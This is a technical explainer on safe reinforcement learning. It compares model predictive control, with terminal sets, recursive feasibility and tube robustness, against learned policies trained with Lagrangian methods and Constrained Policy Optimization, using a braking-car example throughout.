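# Safe reinforcement learning under constraints: solving a trajectory problem at every step or learning a policy in advance

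## The problem: pursuing a goal without breaking a limit

Safe reinforcement learning, a field between machine learning and control engineering, studies agents that learn to pursue a goal while keeping within limits. The agent may be a self-driving car, a drone or the controller of a power grid. Its goal may be to arrive quickly or to use little energy, and its limits may concern the distance to other vehicles, the tilt of an aircraft or the voltage on a line. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no separate way to represent such limits. The agent tries actions, receives a score and learns to favour the actions that score well, and some of the actions it tries are unsafe.

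Two research communities work on the problem. Control engineers start from equations that describe the machine and derive guarantees from them. Reinforcement learning researchers start from data, so their methods adapt well to new settings but seldom come with guarantees. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) tried to give both groups a shared vocabulary. By their count, the literature on safe reinforcement learning had grown from tens of publications to more than a thousand within a few years.

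### States, actions and policies

Both communities usually describe the task as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in a state s, which describes everything that matters for what happens next. It takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the new state depends only on the current state and action. For example, if a car is driving straight at a wall, its state (d, v) is its distance from the wall and its speed, and its action is how hard it brakes. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use such a car as a test case in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, with time steps of 0.1 seconds and a reward of −a², so gentler braking earns a higher reward.

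A dynamics model is a function f that predicts the next state from the present state and action. For the car, over a short time step Δt, it reads

d′ = d − v·Δt, v′ = v − a·Δt.

Applying the model again and again yields a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that the agent passes through. The horizon is the number of steps, or the time, that such a prediction covers. A policy π is a rule that gives an action for every state the agent may meet, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the largest expected total reward,

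E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where E stands for the average over everything random and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

One way to distinguish planning from reinforcement learning is by whether the agent has a model. An agent with a model can try out an action from any state, as often as it likes, without really taking it, while an agent without one learns only from actions it actually takes and cannot undo. *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) adds a second criterion that researchers seldom spell out, which is how the solution is stored. Planning produces a local solution, which covers some of the states and is kept temporarily, whereas reinforcement learning produces a global solution, which covers all states and is stored permanently. The two criteria classify some famous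 methods differently. The game-playing program AlphaZero has both a model of the game and a trained network, so it is planning by the first criterion and reinforcement learning by the second. Moerland and colleagues classify such cases by storage and call them model-based reinforcement learning. A policy trained in a simulator therefore counts as learned, even though the simulator is a model.

### Three ways to write down a limit

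A limit such as "do not get too close" can be written as a formula in several ways. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ones, and three of them are enough to follow the debate over planners and learned policies.

A budget on expected total cost charges the agent a cost c(s, a), never negative, whenever it does something undesirable, and caps the average sum:

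E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ B.

A Markov decision process with such a budget is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). CMDPs are popular because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so methods for one also apply to the other.

A chance constraint over a whole run caps the probability that anything goes wrong between the start and the last step H:

P[ sₜ is unsafe for at least one t from 0 to H ] ≤ δ.

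A hard constraint allows no violation at any step of any run:

h(sₜ) ≤ 0 for every t,

where h is a function that is positive exactly when the agent is over the limit. For the car and the wall, h = −d. If chance disturbances such as gusts of wind affect the next state, the hard constraint has to hold under every disturbance that can occur, so it is achievable only when the disturbances have a known bound.

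These formulas lead to different behaviour. Suppose a car follows a lorry for 100 time steps and incurs an undiscounted cost of 1 at each step where the gap is too small. The table compares three driving policies.

| Driving policy | Average number of steps too close | Trips with any violation | Budget of 1 | Chance limit of 5% | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: too close for one step on every trip | 1 | 100% | met | broken | broken |
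| B: faultless on 99 trips, too close for all 100 steps on the hundredth | 1 | 1% | met | met | broken |
| C: never too close | 0 | 0% | met | met | met |

Policies A and B are equivalent under the budget, although most people would judge them very differently. This is the main criticism of expected costs in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022), which argues that the danger at one state is averaged over the whole trajectory, even though a collision takes only a single time step. Discounting makes this worse. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 adds less than 0.01 to the total.

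Brunke and colleagues define chance constraints for each step separately, so a 99% requirement per step gives a much weaker guarantee over a whole run. If each step just met that requirement and violations at different steps were independent, a run of 100 steps would contain at least one violation 63% of the time.

Some of these constraints imply others. The probability of at least one violation never exceeds the expected number of violations, so an undiscounted budget of 0.05 violations guarantees a chance of at most 5%. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to show that a budget can replace a chance constraint, which is hard to handle directly. The replacement is conservative. A budget of 0.05 rules out policy B, even though B breaks the limit on only 1% of trips. This difference disappears at zero tolerance because costs are never negative, so an expected total of zero means the probability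 of a violation is also zero. Yang and colleagues therefore treat a zero budget as equivalent to a constraint at every step.

A hard constraint at every step can also enforce a cap on a total. Suppose a drone must never use more than 100 units of charge on a flight. If the state includes the remaining charge, the rule becomes "no step may use more than is left". Wachi and colleagues prove that the two versions are equivalent.

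Which version to use depends on how serious a violation would be. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where one violation is catastrophic, as with collisions or the attitude limits of an aircraft. It recommends soft constraints, which discourage violations without excluding them, for preferences and for mistakes the agent can recover from, such as slightly too much speed. Hard constraints require an accurate model and make the agent cautious, which usually lowers its reward. This may partly explain why most research on safe reinforcement learning uses soft constraints, as *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observes. If an agent must never break a limit, though, the requirement is a hard constraint, and allowing a positive budget or a positive chance of failure relaxes it.

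Some algorithms aim to satisfy the constraint only once training has finished. Others must also satisfy it during training, which matters a great deal if training takes place on a real road.

### The braking car

Take the car and the wall again. The car approaches at 10 m/s and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops, so this one can stop in time only if

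v²/(2·5) ≤ d.

At 10 m/s it needs 10 m.

Suppose the car is now 9 m from the wall. The constraint h = −d ≤ 0 still holds, with a margin of 9 m. But even under full braking the car hits the wall 1.4 seconds later at 3.2 m/s, and gentler braking makes the impact harder. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, which *Inevitable collision states* defines as a state from which a collision eventually occurs no matter what trajectory the system follows. *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a small aeroplane that has flown into a cave of winding corridors. The plane may fly on for some time, but possibly no action can prevent a crash, and in that case every state inside the cave is an inevitable collision state.

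Checking only a short way ahead does not solve the problem. During the next second of full braking, the car travels 7.5 m and is still 1.5 m from the wall, so a check with a one-second horizon would detect no violation. The car needs 2 seconds to stop from 10 m/s, so a two-second horizon would be enough at this speed. Yang and colleagues saw the same effect with their own car, which has brakes twice as strong. When their planner enforced the limit over only a few future steps, the car crashed from some starting states in which earlier braking would have avoided the wall. With ten steps, the set of states from which the car stayed safe was almost the largest possible.

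A controlled invariant set makes it possible to answer the question without predicting all the way to the end. It is a set C of states, all of them within the limits, with this property:

for every s in C there is an allowed action a such that f(s, a) is also in C.

One such action keeps the agent in C for a step, the next state again has such an action, and so on for ever. For the car the set consists of all states with v²/10 ≤ d, and a short calculation shows why. Call m = d − v²/10 the margin. While the car moves and brakes at rate a, with time treated as continuous, the margin changes at the rate

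−v·(1 − a/5).

Full braking (a = 5) holds the margin constant, and anything gentler shrinks it. A driver who starts with a positive margin and brakes fully from the moment it reaches zero never hits the wall. At 20 m from the wall and 10 m/s, the margin is 10 m, and coasting uses it up in one second. At 9 m and the same speed, the margin is −1 m, and no action can raise it. A stationary car's margin equals its distance from the wall, so this car cannot stop before hitting the wall.

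So a state is safe if and only if it lies in C, and the sign of d alone is not enough to determine that. Yu and colleagues make the same distinction between the safe set, which contains every state that is within the limit now, and the largest feasible set, which contains only the states from which some policy can keep the system within the limit.

The condition v²/10 ≤ d describes the maximum controlled invariant set. *Convex computation of the maximum controlled invariant set for polynomial control systems* (2013) defines this as the set of all initial states that the agent can keep within the constraints forever. Smaller controlled invariant sets also exist, such as the set of states in which the car is parked, but a car restricted to that set can't drive. A stricter rule such as v²/2 ≤ d defines another, but it requires d to be at least 50 m at 10 m/s. When Yang and colleagues tried that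 rule, their car slowed down immediately, whereas under the maximum set it held its speed for some time before braking. Using too small a set therefore reduces performance, but a set larger than the maximum would include states from which the agent can't avoid breaking a constraint.

For a car with two state variables, the largest control invariant set can be written in one line. For a robot with dozens of joints, nobody can write it down by hand, and the exact numerical method divides the state space into a grid, so its computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Computing control invariant sets is easy* (2017) traces the first important results on these sets to the early 1970s and attributes the later surge of interest to their use in planning, where requiring a plan to end in such a set can ensure recursive feasibility (the planning problem, once solvable, stays solvable).

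### An answer for now or a rule for every state

Every controlled invariant set comes with a policy. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) defines a set as controlled invariant if and only if some feedback rule keeps the agent inside it. For the car, the rule is to brake fully when the margin reaches zero. The dispute is about how an agent should choose its actions when nobody can derive such a rule on paper.

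In one approach, model predictive control (MPC), the agent starts from its current state and searches for the best sequence of actions that respects the model and the limits over a finite horizon. It applies the first action, discards the rest, and solves the problem again from its new state at the next step. The other approach trains a policy, usually a neural network, on many states in advance, so the agent only has to evaluate the policy in operation. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* that MPC also defines a policy, since it yields an action for any state in which the problem has a solution. The two approaches differ in when the computation happens and whether the limits are still explicit when the agent acts.

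Suppose rain reduces the car's braking from 5 to 3 m/s². The stopping distance at 10 m/s grows from 10 m to 16.7 m. Once its model is updated with the new braking figure, a planner accounts for the longer distance in its next plan. A network trained only on dry roads has learned the shorter distance and needs retraining. Its designers could have avoided this by varying the grip during training and giving the network a way to sense it. But the planner depends on someone supplying the new braking figure, and it has to solve a constrained optimisation problem within every time step. Reiter and colleagues similarly note that MPC handles constraints and changed conditions naturally but needs heavy computation in operation, while a learned policy runs fast but needs long training and generalises poorly to situations unlike those it trained on.

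A third view is that there is no need to choose between the two methods, because each is often strong where the other is weak. Brunke and colleagues consider the combination of models and data a promising direction for robotics. In one arrangement, a learned policy proposes an action and a safety filter changes it only if it would risk breaking a limit. In another, the planner still chooses the actions, and learning improves its model, its objective or its estimate of what happens beyond the planning horizon. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* favours a version of the filter, with penalties for unsafe behaviour during training and a hard check during operation. These combinations need training data as well as a model, and many still need a solver that finishes before the next action is due.

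## The case for solving a constrained problem at every step

The case for model predictive control (MPC) starts from the fact that a policy has to give an action for every state the agent may meet, while the agent is only ever in one state at a time. Dynamic programming, the classical way to compute a best policy, works backwards from the end of a task and stores an action for every state, which is impractical once the state has more than a few variables. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017), in *Model Predictive Control*, describe MPC as a practical way to compute the same actions one state at a time. If nothing about the future is uncertain, solving the planning problem from the current state gives the same action that dynamic programming would have stored for it.

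Their simplest example has one state variable x, the model x′ = x + a, actions between −1 and 1, a two-step horizon and a cost equal to the sum of the squared states and actions. Solving this for every x gives the policy a = −3x/5 when x lies between −5/3 and 5/3, and the largest allowed action towards zero everywhere else. An MPC controller produces exactly these actions without anyone deriving the formula, which nobody can do for a problem with many variables and limits.

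The idea dates back to at least 1967, when a book by Lee and Markus, quoted by Rawlings and colleagues, described the routine of measuring the state, quickly computing a plan, following its first part for a short time and then starting again. Interest surged in 1978, when engineers promoted the method for industrial processes, and it has had thousands of applications since. Nikolaou notes in *Model Predictive Controllers* that MPC had been used successfully for almost two decades before anyone published a rigorous stability proof for the constrained version. The industrial record therefore shows that the method works, but the guarantees described below can't explain why the early controllers succeeded.

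### The planning problem

At each time step, the controller solves a problem of this form for the next n steps:

minimise Σₖ ℓ(sₖ, aₖ) + F(sₙ), with k running from 0 to n − 1,

subject to

- s₀ = the state just measured,
- sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, aₖ),
- h(sₖ) ≤ 0 and aₖ in A,
- sₙ in T.

The stage cost ℓ is the cost of each step of the plan, and the terminal cost F estimates the cost of the task after the plan ends. The dynamics model f and the constraint function h are those of the previous section, and A is the set of allowed actions. Every plan must end in the terminal set T, which is safe. A plan that meets all these conditions is feasible, and the solver looks for the feasible plan with the lowest total cost.

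The format can handle some constraints that don't fit h or A directly. For example, a limit on how fast an action may change compares two successive actions, but adding the previous action to the state turns it into an ordinary limit on the current state and action.

### One control cycle

The car from the previous section is now 15 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds and the horizon is ten steps, or one second. The brakes can produce any deceleration a from 0 to 5 m/s². The stage cost is a², which penalizes gentle braking only lightly, and the terminal cost is zero. The terminal set contains the states with v²/10 ≤ d, from which full braking stops the car in time. To agree with that formula, the model has to include the distance that braking saves within a step, so the distance update becomes d′ = d − v·Δt + a·Δt²/2.

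1. The sensors measure the state: 15 m and 10 m/s.
2. The solver searches for the cheapest feasible plan. Coasting would cost nothing, but after a second it would leave the car 5 m from the wall at a speed that needs 10 m to stop, which is outside the terminal set. The cheapest plan that ends inside it brakes at 2.6 m/s² at first and eases to 1.7 m/s² by the tenth step. It ends at 7.85 m/s and 6.16 m from the wall, exactly the distance the car would then need.
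3. The car brakes at 2.6 m/s² for 0.1 seconds.
4. The controller discards the other nine actions, measures the new state (14.01 m and 9.74 m/s) and solves the problem again.

The second plan starts by braking at 2.8 m/s², although the first plan had scheduled 2.5 m/s² for that moment, because the horizon now extends a tenth of a second further and its end is closer to the wall. An MPC controller's behaviour generally differs from its plans in this way.

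### Why the plan must end in a safe set

Suppose the terminal set is removed and everything else stays the same. From 15 m, a second of coasting breaks no limit and incurs no penalty, so the car coasts. It does the same at each step down to 10 m, where a second of coasting would bring it just up to the wall. One step later, it is 9 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and no action can prevent a collision.

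The controller still has a feasible plan at this point, because braking fully for one second leaves the car 1.5 m short of the wall. But the car is then moving at 5 m/s and needs another 2.5 m to stop.

With the terminal condition v²/10 ≤ d restored, this plan fails because 5²/10 = 2.5 is more than 1.5. Every gentler plan fails by more, so the problem is infeasible. This is the correct result, since a crash is already certain. From 10 m away at the same speed, full braking ends at 5 m/s with 2.5 m to go, which just satisfies the condition. More usefully, the condition rules out a second of coasting once the car is less than 20 m away, so a car that obeys it from the start never reaches a state where a crash is certain.

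A longer horizon would also have prevented this crash, but we can choose one that is long enough only because we know the car's stopping time. With a terminal set, we don't need to know how far ahead a constraint violation could occur.

### Why a solvable problem stays solvable

The central theorem about MPC is that if the first planning problem has a solution, every later one does too. This property is called recursive feasibility, and the proof constructs the next plan from the current one.

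Suppose the controller has found a feasible plan a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁, which the model predicts will take the agent through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. The last state sₙ lies in T. Suppose also that T comes with a backup controller κ, a simple rule such as "brake fully", and that for every state s in T

- s is within the limits, so h(s) ≤ 0,
- κ(s) is an allowed action,
- f(s, κ(s)) is again in T.

The agent applies a₀ and arrives at s₁. Consider the plan

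a₁, a₂, …, aₙ₋₁, κ(sₙ).

The new plan is the old plan without its first action and with one action of the backup controller added at the end. It passes through the same states as the old plan up to sₙ. The states up to sₙ₋₁ met the limits in the old plan, and sₙ meets them because it lies in T. The added action is allowed and leads to another state in T. So the new plan satisfies every condition, and the problem at s₁ has a solution. The same argument applies at every later step.

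For example, the car at 10 m has only one feasible plan, which is ten steps of full braking. After one step it is at 9.025 m and 9.5 m/s, and the remaining nine steps would take it to 2.5 m and 5 m/s. One more step of full braking would take it to 2.025 m and 4.5 m/s, where its stopping distance is 4.5²/10 = 2.025 m, exactly the distance it has left.

The proof does not require the plan to be optimal. The shifted plan is available before the solver starts, and Rawlings and colleagues use this to build a version of MPC in which the solver may stop early, as long as it returns a plan whose objective value is no worse than the shifted plan's. This matters for nonlinear models, where the solver usually cannot find the true optimum.

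The same shift also explains the terminal cost F. If one step of the backup controller always lowers F by at least the stage cost of that step, the shifted plan costs less than the old one by at least ℓ(s₀, a₀), the cost of the step just taken. The optimal cost therefore keeps falling until the agent reaches its target, provided that ℓ is positive everywhere else. The same construction thus gives both safety and progress. Researchers first required every plan to end exactly at the target, and later allowed plans to end anywhere in a set around it. Mayne, Rawlings, Rao and Scokaert collected the conditions into a short list of axioms in a 2000 review.

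Recent work still relies on the argument. *SDC-Based Model Predictive Control* (2025) applies it to a quadrotor, and *A Unified Framework for Robust Data-Driven Model Predictive Control with Terminal Ingredients* (2026) applies it to a controller that makes predictions from recorded inputs and outputs.

The theorem is only as good as its assumptions. Without an invariant terminal set, the car coasts into the hopeless state as described above. The proof also assumes that the model is exact, so that the agent really does arrive at s₁. Suppose the brakes deliver 4.5 m/s² when the model says 5. Starting from 10 m, the car is at 9.02 m and 9.55 m/s after one step, and by the controller's own formula it now needs 9.12 m. The problem has become infeasible after a tenth of a second. This is what Reiter and colleagues mean when they describe MPC's guarantee as relative to a particular model of the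 environment. (Whether it can survive when the model is learned from data is a separate question.)

The third assumption is that the controller's state estimate is accurate. If a sensor reads 10 m when the wall is 9.5 m away, the controller finds a feasible plan, brakes fully and hits the wall at 2.2 m/s.

### Planning with disturbances

Defenders of MPC argue that it can handle inexact predictions as long as the error has a known bound. Suppose an unknown push w is added to the state at each step. The agent may then follow any of a set of trajectories, one for each possible sequence of pushes. Control engineers call this set a tube, and a hard constraint requires the entire tube to stay within the limits.

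Rawlings and colleagues illustrate this with the model x′ = x + a + w, where w can be anything between −1 and 1. If the plan is a fixed list of actions, the values of w can add up, so after i steps the state can be as far as i from its planned value in either direction. With a limit of |x| ≤ 10, a ten-step plan would have to aim for exactly zero at the end, and no eleven-step plan could guarantee that the state stays within the limit.

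That is far too pessimistic, because the agent will not follow a fixed list. It will see where each push has taken it and correct for it. A prediction that leaves out these corrections overstates the danger, and the controller becomes needlessly cautious or finds no plan at all. The remedy is to put the corrections into the prediction. Let x̄ and ā be the nominal state and action, meaning those of an imaginary agent that no push ever disturbs, and let the real agent apply

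a = ā + K(x − x̄).

With K = −1/2, the error e = x − x̄ follows e′ = e/2 + w. Each step halves the old error before adding a new push, so the error stays below 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, however long the horizon. If the nominal plan keeps |x̄| ≤ 8, the real state will therefore satisfy |x| ≤ 10. In another comparison with the same model, Rawlings and colleagues measured the gap between the trajectories under constant pushes of +1 and −1. After three steps, the gap was 6 with fixed actions and 3.4 with feedback. Over longer horizons, the gap grows by 2 per step with fixed actions but levels off at 3.24 with feedback.

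Choosing the best correction rule for every future step is about as hard as dynamic programming, so in tube MPC the designer fixes K in advance, computes a set S that the error can never leave, and tightens the state limits by the size of S. The action limits must be tightened too, because the corrections use part of the range. In the example, the correction can reach 1, so if actions may lie between −3 and 3, the nominal plan can only use −2 to 2. In operation, the controller solves an ordinary MPC problem for the nominal state under the tightened limits and adds the correction K(x − x̄) to the planned action. Pushes don't affect the nominal state, so the shifted-plan proof applies to it unchanged. The difference between the real and nominal states stays within S, so the real state never breaks the original limits.

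Allowing for disturbances leaves the controller with fewer plans to choose from. If the car's braking may fall anywhere between 4.5 and 5 m/s², it has to plan for the weaker figure, and the terminal condition becomes v²/9 ≤ d. At 10 m/s it then needs 11.1 m to stop instead of 10 m. In larger systems, some of the loss comes from approximation, because S is hard to compute exactly and designers use an upper bound. Rawlings and colleagues work through a two-variable system with limits of 1 and disturbances of up to 0.1. No plan was feasible when they computed the bound from three terms of the error sum, but some were with four. Designers can also reduce the loss by tightening the constraints less on the early steps of a plan than on later ones, since errors take time to build up, or by letting the solver choose a better centre for the tube at every step.

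None of this protects against a disturbance larger than the assumed bound, and Rawlings and colleagues warn that a system may still need fault detection and a safe recovery procedure. *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (2022) aims for a different guarantee, input-to-state stability, for cases where no bound is known. This means that the agent's deviation from its target stays within a range that depends on the size of the disturbances.

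### How much error an ordinary controller tolerates

Tubes take design effort and make the agent more cautious. Nominal MPC, which plans as though there were no disturbances, can often cope with small ones without a tube, but not always.

One exception, which Rawlings and colleagues take from a 2004 article by Teel, has two state variables and the model

x₁′ = x₁(1 − a), x₂′ = |x|·a,

where |x| is the distance from the origin and a lies between −1 and 1. The controller plans two steps ahead and every plan must end at the origin. Whenever x₁ is not zero, the only feasible plan is a = 1 followed by a = 0, and it works perfectly. Now add a tiny constant push δ to both variables. x₁ never quite reaches zero, so the controller applies a = 1 for ever, and x₂ grows by at least δ at every step without end. This happens however small δ is.

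Baldivieso Monasterios (2018), in *Model predictive control of linear systems with preview information*, calls such cases of zero robustness well documented, but adds that nominal MPC with a linear model does tolerate bounded disturbances. The difference lies in how the optimal cost depends on the state. If it varies continuously, as it does for linear models with linear constraints, a small disturbance raises the cost of the next plan only slightly, by less than the cost falls at each step anyway. In Teel's example, a minute change in x₁ switches the controller to a completely different plan. *Fast Switching in Mixed-Integer Model Predictive Control* (2024) summarises further results that extend this inherent robustness to small errors in the estimated state, suboptimal plans and wrong model parameters. It then relies on these results to treat the rounding of an action to a whole number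 as another small disturbance.

These results are less useful than they seem for an agent that must never break a limit. The general theorem proves that some tolerance exists but doesn't give its size. When Rawlings and colleagues analyse nominal MPC under bounded disturbances, they assume limits on the actions and a terminal set, but no limits on the states along the way. Their result shows that the agent ends up close to its target and that the problem stays solvable, but not that the agent stays within state limits on the way there. The car at 10 m has no tolerance, since any shortfall in braking makes its problem infeasible. Plans that score well on the objective also tend to use up whatever slack they have, as the plan from 15 m did when it ended exactly on the edge of the terminal set. Inherent robustness is a good reason to expect nominal MPC to behave well in general, but a hard constraint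 on the state needs a deliberately designed margin.

### Changing the limits and reading the plans

In a planner, each limit is a separate constraint in the problem, and an operator can change it between steps. If a lorry stops 5 m in front of the wall, the controller subtracts 5 from d. If a speed limit comes into force, the controller adds a constraint on v. As with the wet road, a learned policy can adapt to such a change only if its designers prepared it for that change during training.

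The advantage is real, but the recursive feasibility proof assumes that the limits don't change. A new limit is safe to introduce when the shifted plan, including its backup action, already satisfies it and the terminal set still meets the proof's requirements. If the lorry appears when the car has only 3 m of margin, no feasible plan exists, and a planner does no better than any other method. Changes to the model also affect the terminal set. When rain cuts the braking from 5 to 3 m/s², the terminal condition has to become v²/6 ≤ d, and a controller that updated its model but kept v²/10 ≤ d would lose its guarantee. The car needs only one number changed, but a terminal set that took a long time to compute may have to be recomputed, or sets for several conditions prepared in advance.

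A planner also lets an engineer or a monitoring program check the predicted states before the agent moves, to see how close each one comes to a limit and whether the last one lies in the terminal set. Many solvers also return a number for each active limit, which is the rate at which relaxing that limit would lower the cost of the plan. In the one-variable example from the start of this section, with x = 2, the plan would have a lower cost if the controller could push harder than −1 allows. The number for that limit is 0.5, so relaxing it slightly would lower the cost by half the amount of the relaxation (with the cost defined as half the sum of squares). A neural network that returns only an action provides neither predicted states nor these numbers.

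Such a plan is useful for safety because it is a complete fallback. If the model is right, the agent could follow the plan to its end, hand over to the backup controller and stay within the limits forever. The plan is a poor forecast of what the agent will do, since the controller will replace it at the next step.

### Finding a terminal set

The proof requires a terminal set, but it doesn't have to be the largest controlled invariant set, which the previous section explained is so hard to compute. Any invariant set within the limits will do, and the smallest is a single state in which the agent can rest. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) explains that the smaller the terminal set, the fewer states the controller can start from. If the car's plans must end at a standstill, a one-second horizon has no feasible plan at 10 m/s, even on an empty road a kilometre long,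 because the brakes can only reduce the speed by 5 m/s in that time. A two-second horizon is long enough. If the terminal set is the largest invariant set, the controller can start from every state from which the agent can stay safe, whatever the horizon. A designer can therefore make up for a modest terminal set with a longer horizon, which requires more computation in every step.

A standard recipe gives something in between. The designer picks a resting state, approximates the model near it by a linear one and chooses a linear backup controller a = Ks that steers the linear model to rest. Solving a matrix equation then gives a function F(s) = ½·sᵀPs that falls at every step under the backup controller. The set of states with F(s) ≤ c is an ellipsoid around the resting state. The designer shrinks c until the whole ellipsoid is within the limits, the backup actions are all allowed, and the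 error of the linear approximation is too small to stop F from falling. The resulting ellipsoid is invariant for the true nonlinear model, and F also serves as the terminal cost. *SDC-Based Model Predictive Control* uses this recipe for its quadrotor and obtains the backup gain by linearising the model at its equilibrium. *Parallel Explicit Model Predictive Control* (2019) notes that generic methods exist for building both terminal sets and terminal costs. Linear models also allow larger sets with flat faces, but Rawlings and colleagues consider these too complex for the problems industry routinely faces, because they take so many inequalities to describe.

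The terminal set can also grow with experience. When the solver finds a feasible plan, the states along that plan are known to have a safe continuation. *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control* (2021) therefore adds the results of solved problems to the terminal set, in a way that preserves recursive feasibility when the planning problem is convex. The designer can then start with a small, conservative set and let it expand.

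Some researchers leave out the terminal set. One method multiplies the terminal cost by a large factor, so that the lowest-cost plans end in the terminal set without an explicit constraint. This works only from a limited region of starting states, which grows with the factor. Others rely on a sufficiently long horizon, which would also work in the car example. Rawlings and colleagues regard the first method as an implicit terminal constraint. They also cite a 2013 result by Mayne that a longer horizon is guaranteed to enlarge the set of solvable states only if there is a terminal constraint, explicit or implicit. They use this guaranteed growth to ensure recursive feasibility.

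So the objection can be answered wherever the agent has a safe resting state and a decent model of what happens near it. A car can park, a quadrotor can hover and a chemical plant can hold a steady temperature. The recipe helps much less where safety depends on what others do. A car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway satisfies v²/10 ≤ d but may still be in danger.

Even with a good terminal set, designers usually can't determine exactly which states the controller can find a plan from. Rawlings and colleagues write that for most systems of industrial size, this region has to be estimated by simulation. According to the theorem, a controller that starts inside the region will stay there, and the first attempt to solve the problem shows whether it started inside.

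## The case for learning a policy in advance

Tube MPC avoids the hard problem of finding the best correction for every future step, while policy learning solves it approximately. The designer has a neural network control the agent in many simulated runs that include gusts, slips and sensor noise, and adjusts the network until its average total reward is high. The resulting policy already specifies how the agent will react to whatever may happen during a run.

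*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has to reach a rock on the far side of a pond. The shortest path runs close to the water, and a robot whose movements are uncertain will sometimes fall in. A planner that predicts a single trajectory treats a path ten centimetres from the water as just as safe as one a metre away, since neither touches the water. A policy trained on thousands of noisy runs is penalised for the falls, so it can learn to keep a wider margin. The planner can also keep a margin by using a tube around its predicted trajectory, but only if someone supplies a bound on the disturbance.

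The second argument for learning is that it needs no differentiable model. Most MPC solvers have to compute how the predicted state changes when an action changes slightly, which is awkward when a foot hits the ground or the input is a camera image. A policy gradient method needs only data from trial runs. It adds some randomness to the actions, then makes those that led to more reward than usual more likely. The simulator can be a black box, or the policy can be trained on the real machine without a simulator if mistakes there are tolerable.

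The third advantage is that a trained policy needs little computation. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) controlled a simulated humanoid with 102 state variables and 10 action variables, using a network with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. Choosing an action takes the same roughly 9,000 multiplications in every state, with no search that might fail to finish. This is attractive for fast machines such as racing drones.

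The remaining problem is how to enforce the limit. If a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has a modest number of states and a known model, linear programming finds its best policy exactly. This is not feasible for a humanoid, so the designer has to build the limit into the training.

### Putting a price on cost

The usual method, named after the mathematician Lagrange, turns the cost into a price. Let R(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π, C(π) its expected total cost and B the budget. The Lagrangian is

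L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ·(C(π) − B),

where the multiplier λ, which is never negative, is the price of one unit of cost.

Choosing λ by hand is difficult. In one of the tests by Achiam and colleagues, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle, but the safe zone was narrower than the circle. When the penalty was 1 per unit of cost, the robot collected its reward but incurred very high costs, and when the penalty was 5, it avoided the costs but never learned to earn any reward. The Lagrangian method therefore adjusts λ during training.

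1. The agent follows the current policy for a number of runs and records the states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. The algorithm updates the policy. It replaces each reward r by r − λc and takes an improvement step with an ordinary reinforcement learning method.
3. The algorithm updates the multiplier: λ becomes λ + η·(C(π) − B), or zero if that number is negative. The step size η sets how fast the price reacts.
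4. The cycle starts again with the new policy and the new price.

Suppose the budget is 25, the measured average cost is 40 and the step size η is 0.01. The Lagrange multiplier rises by 0.15, and the next policy update puts more weight on avoiding cost. If the average cost then drops to 15, the multiplier falls by 0.1.

The multiplier rises only after the agent has exceeded the cost limit, so policies during training may break the limit even if the final one keeps it. Under the Lagrangian method, the four-legged robot roughly respected the limit until about the 350th training iteration, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could follow. Starting with a very high multiplier does not really solve the problem. In simpler tasks, Achiam and colleagues started it at 1,000, which kept the cost within the limit but could reduce the reward substantially.

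### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) so that every intermediate policy would at least nearly satisfy the constraints. At each training update, CPO solves a small constrained problem and calculates the penalty weight from scratch, rather than gradually adjusting it between updates.

The difficulty is that the algorithm only has data from the current policy πₖ, and the cost of a new policy is unknown until the agent has tried it. CPO estimates it from advantages. The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is the extra future cost of taking action a in state s, compared with what the current policy would incur from there on average. The reward advantage A_R is the same quantity for reward. CPO then looks for the new policy π that

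maximises E[A_R(s, a)]

subject to

- C(πₖ) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ B,
- D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ.

Both averages use actions from the new policy but states from the old one. This causes error in the estimate, because the new policy will visit different states. The second condition keeps that error small. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. The policies within distance δ of the old one form the trust region.

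If each update solves this problem exactly, the new policy's cost satisfies

C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ B + √(2δ)·γ·ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. So CPO never guaranteed that the budget holds. It guaranteed a limit on the excess, and the limit can be very loose. Take δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1. The permitted excess is then 140. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted total cost above 100, so in this case the bound rules out nothing.

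Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that does guarantee the policy stays within the budget at every iteration, provided the first policy does. This update penalizes any change in the policy, and with a discount factor near 1 the penalty is so large that training would make very little progress. They chose the trust region because it allows larger steps.

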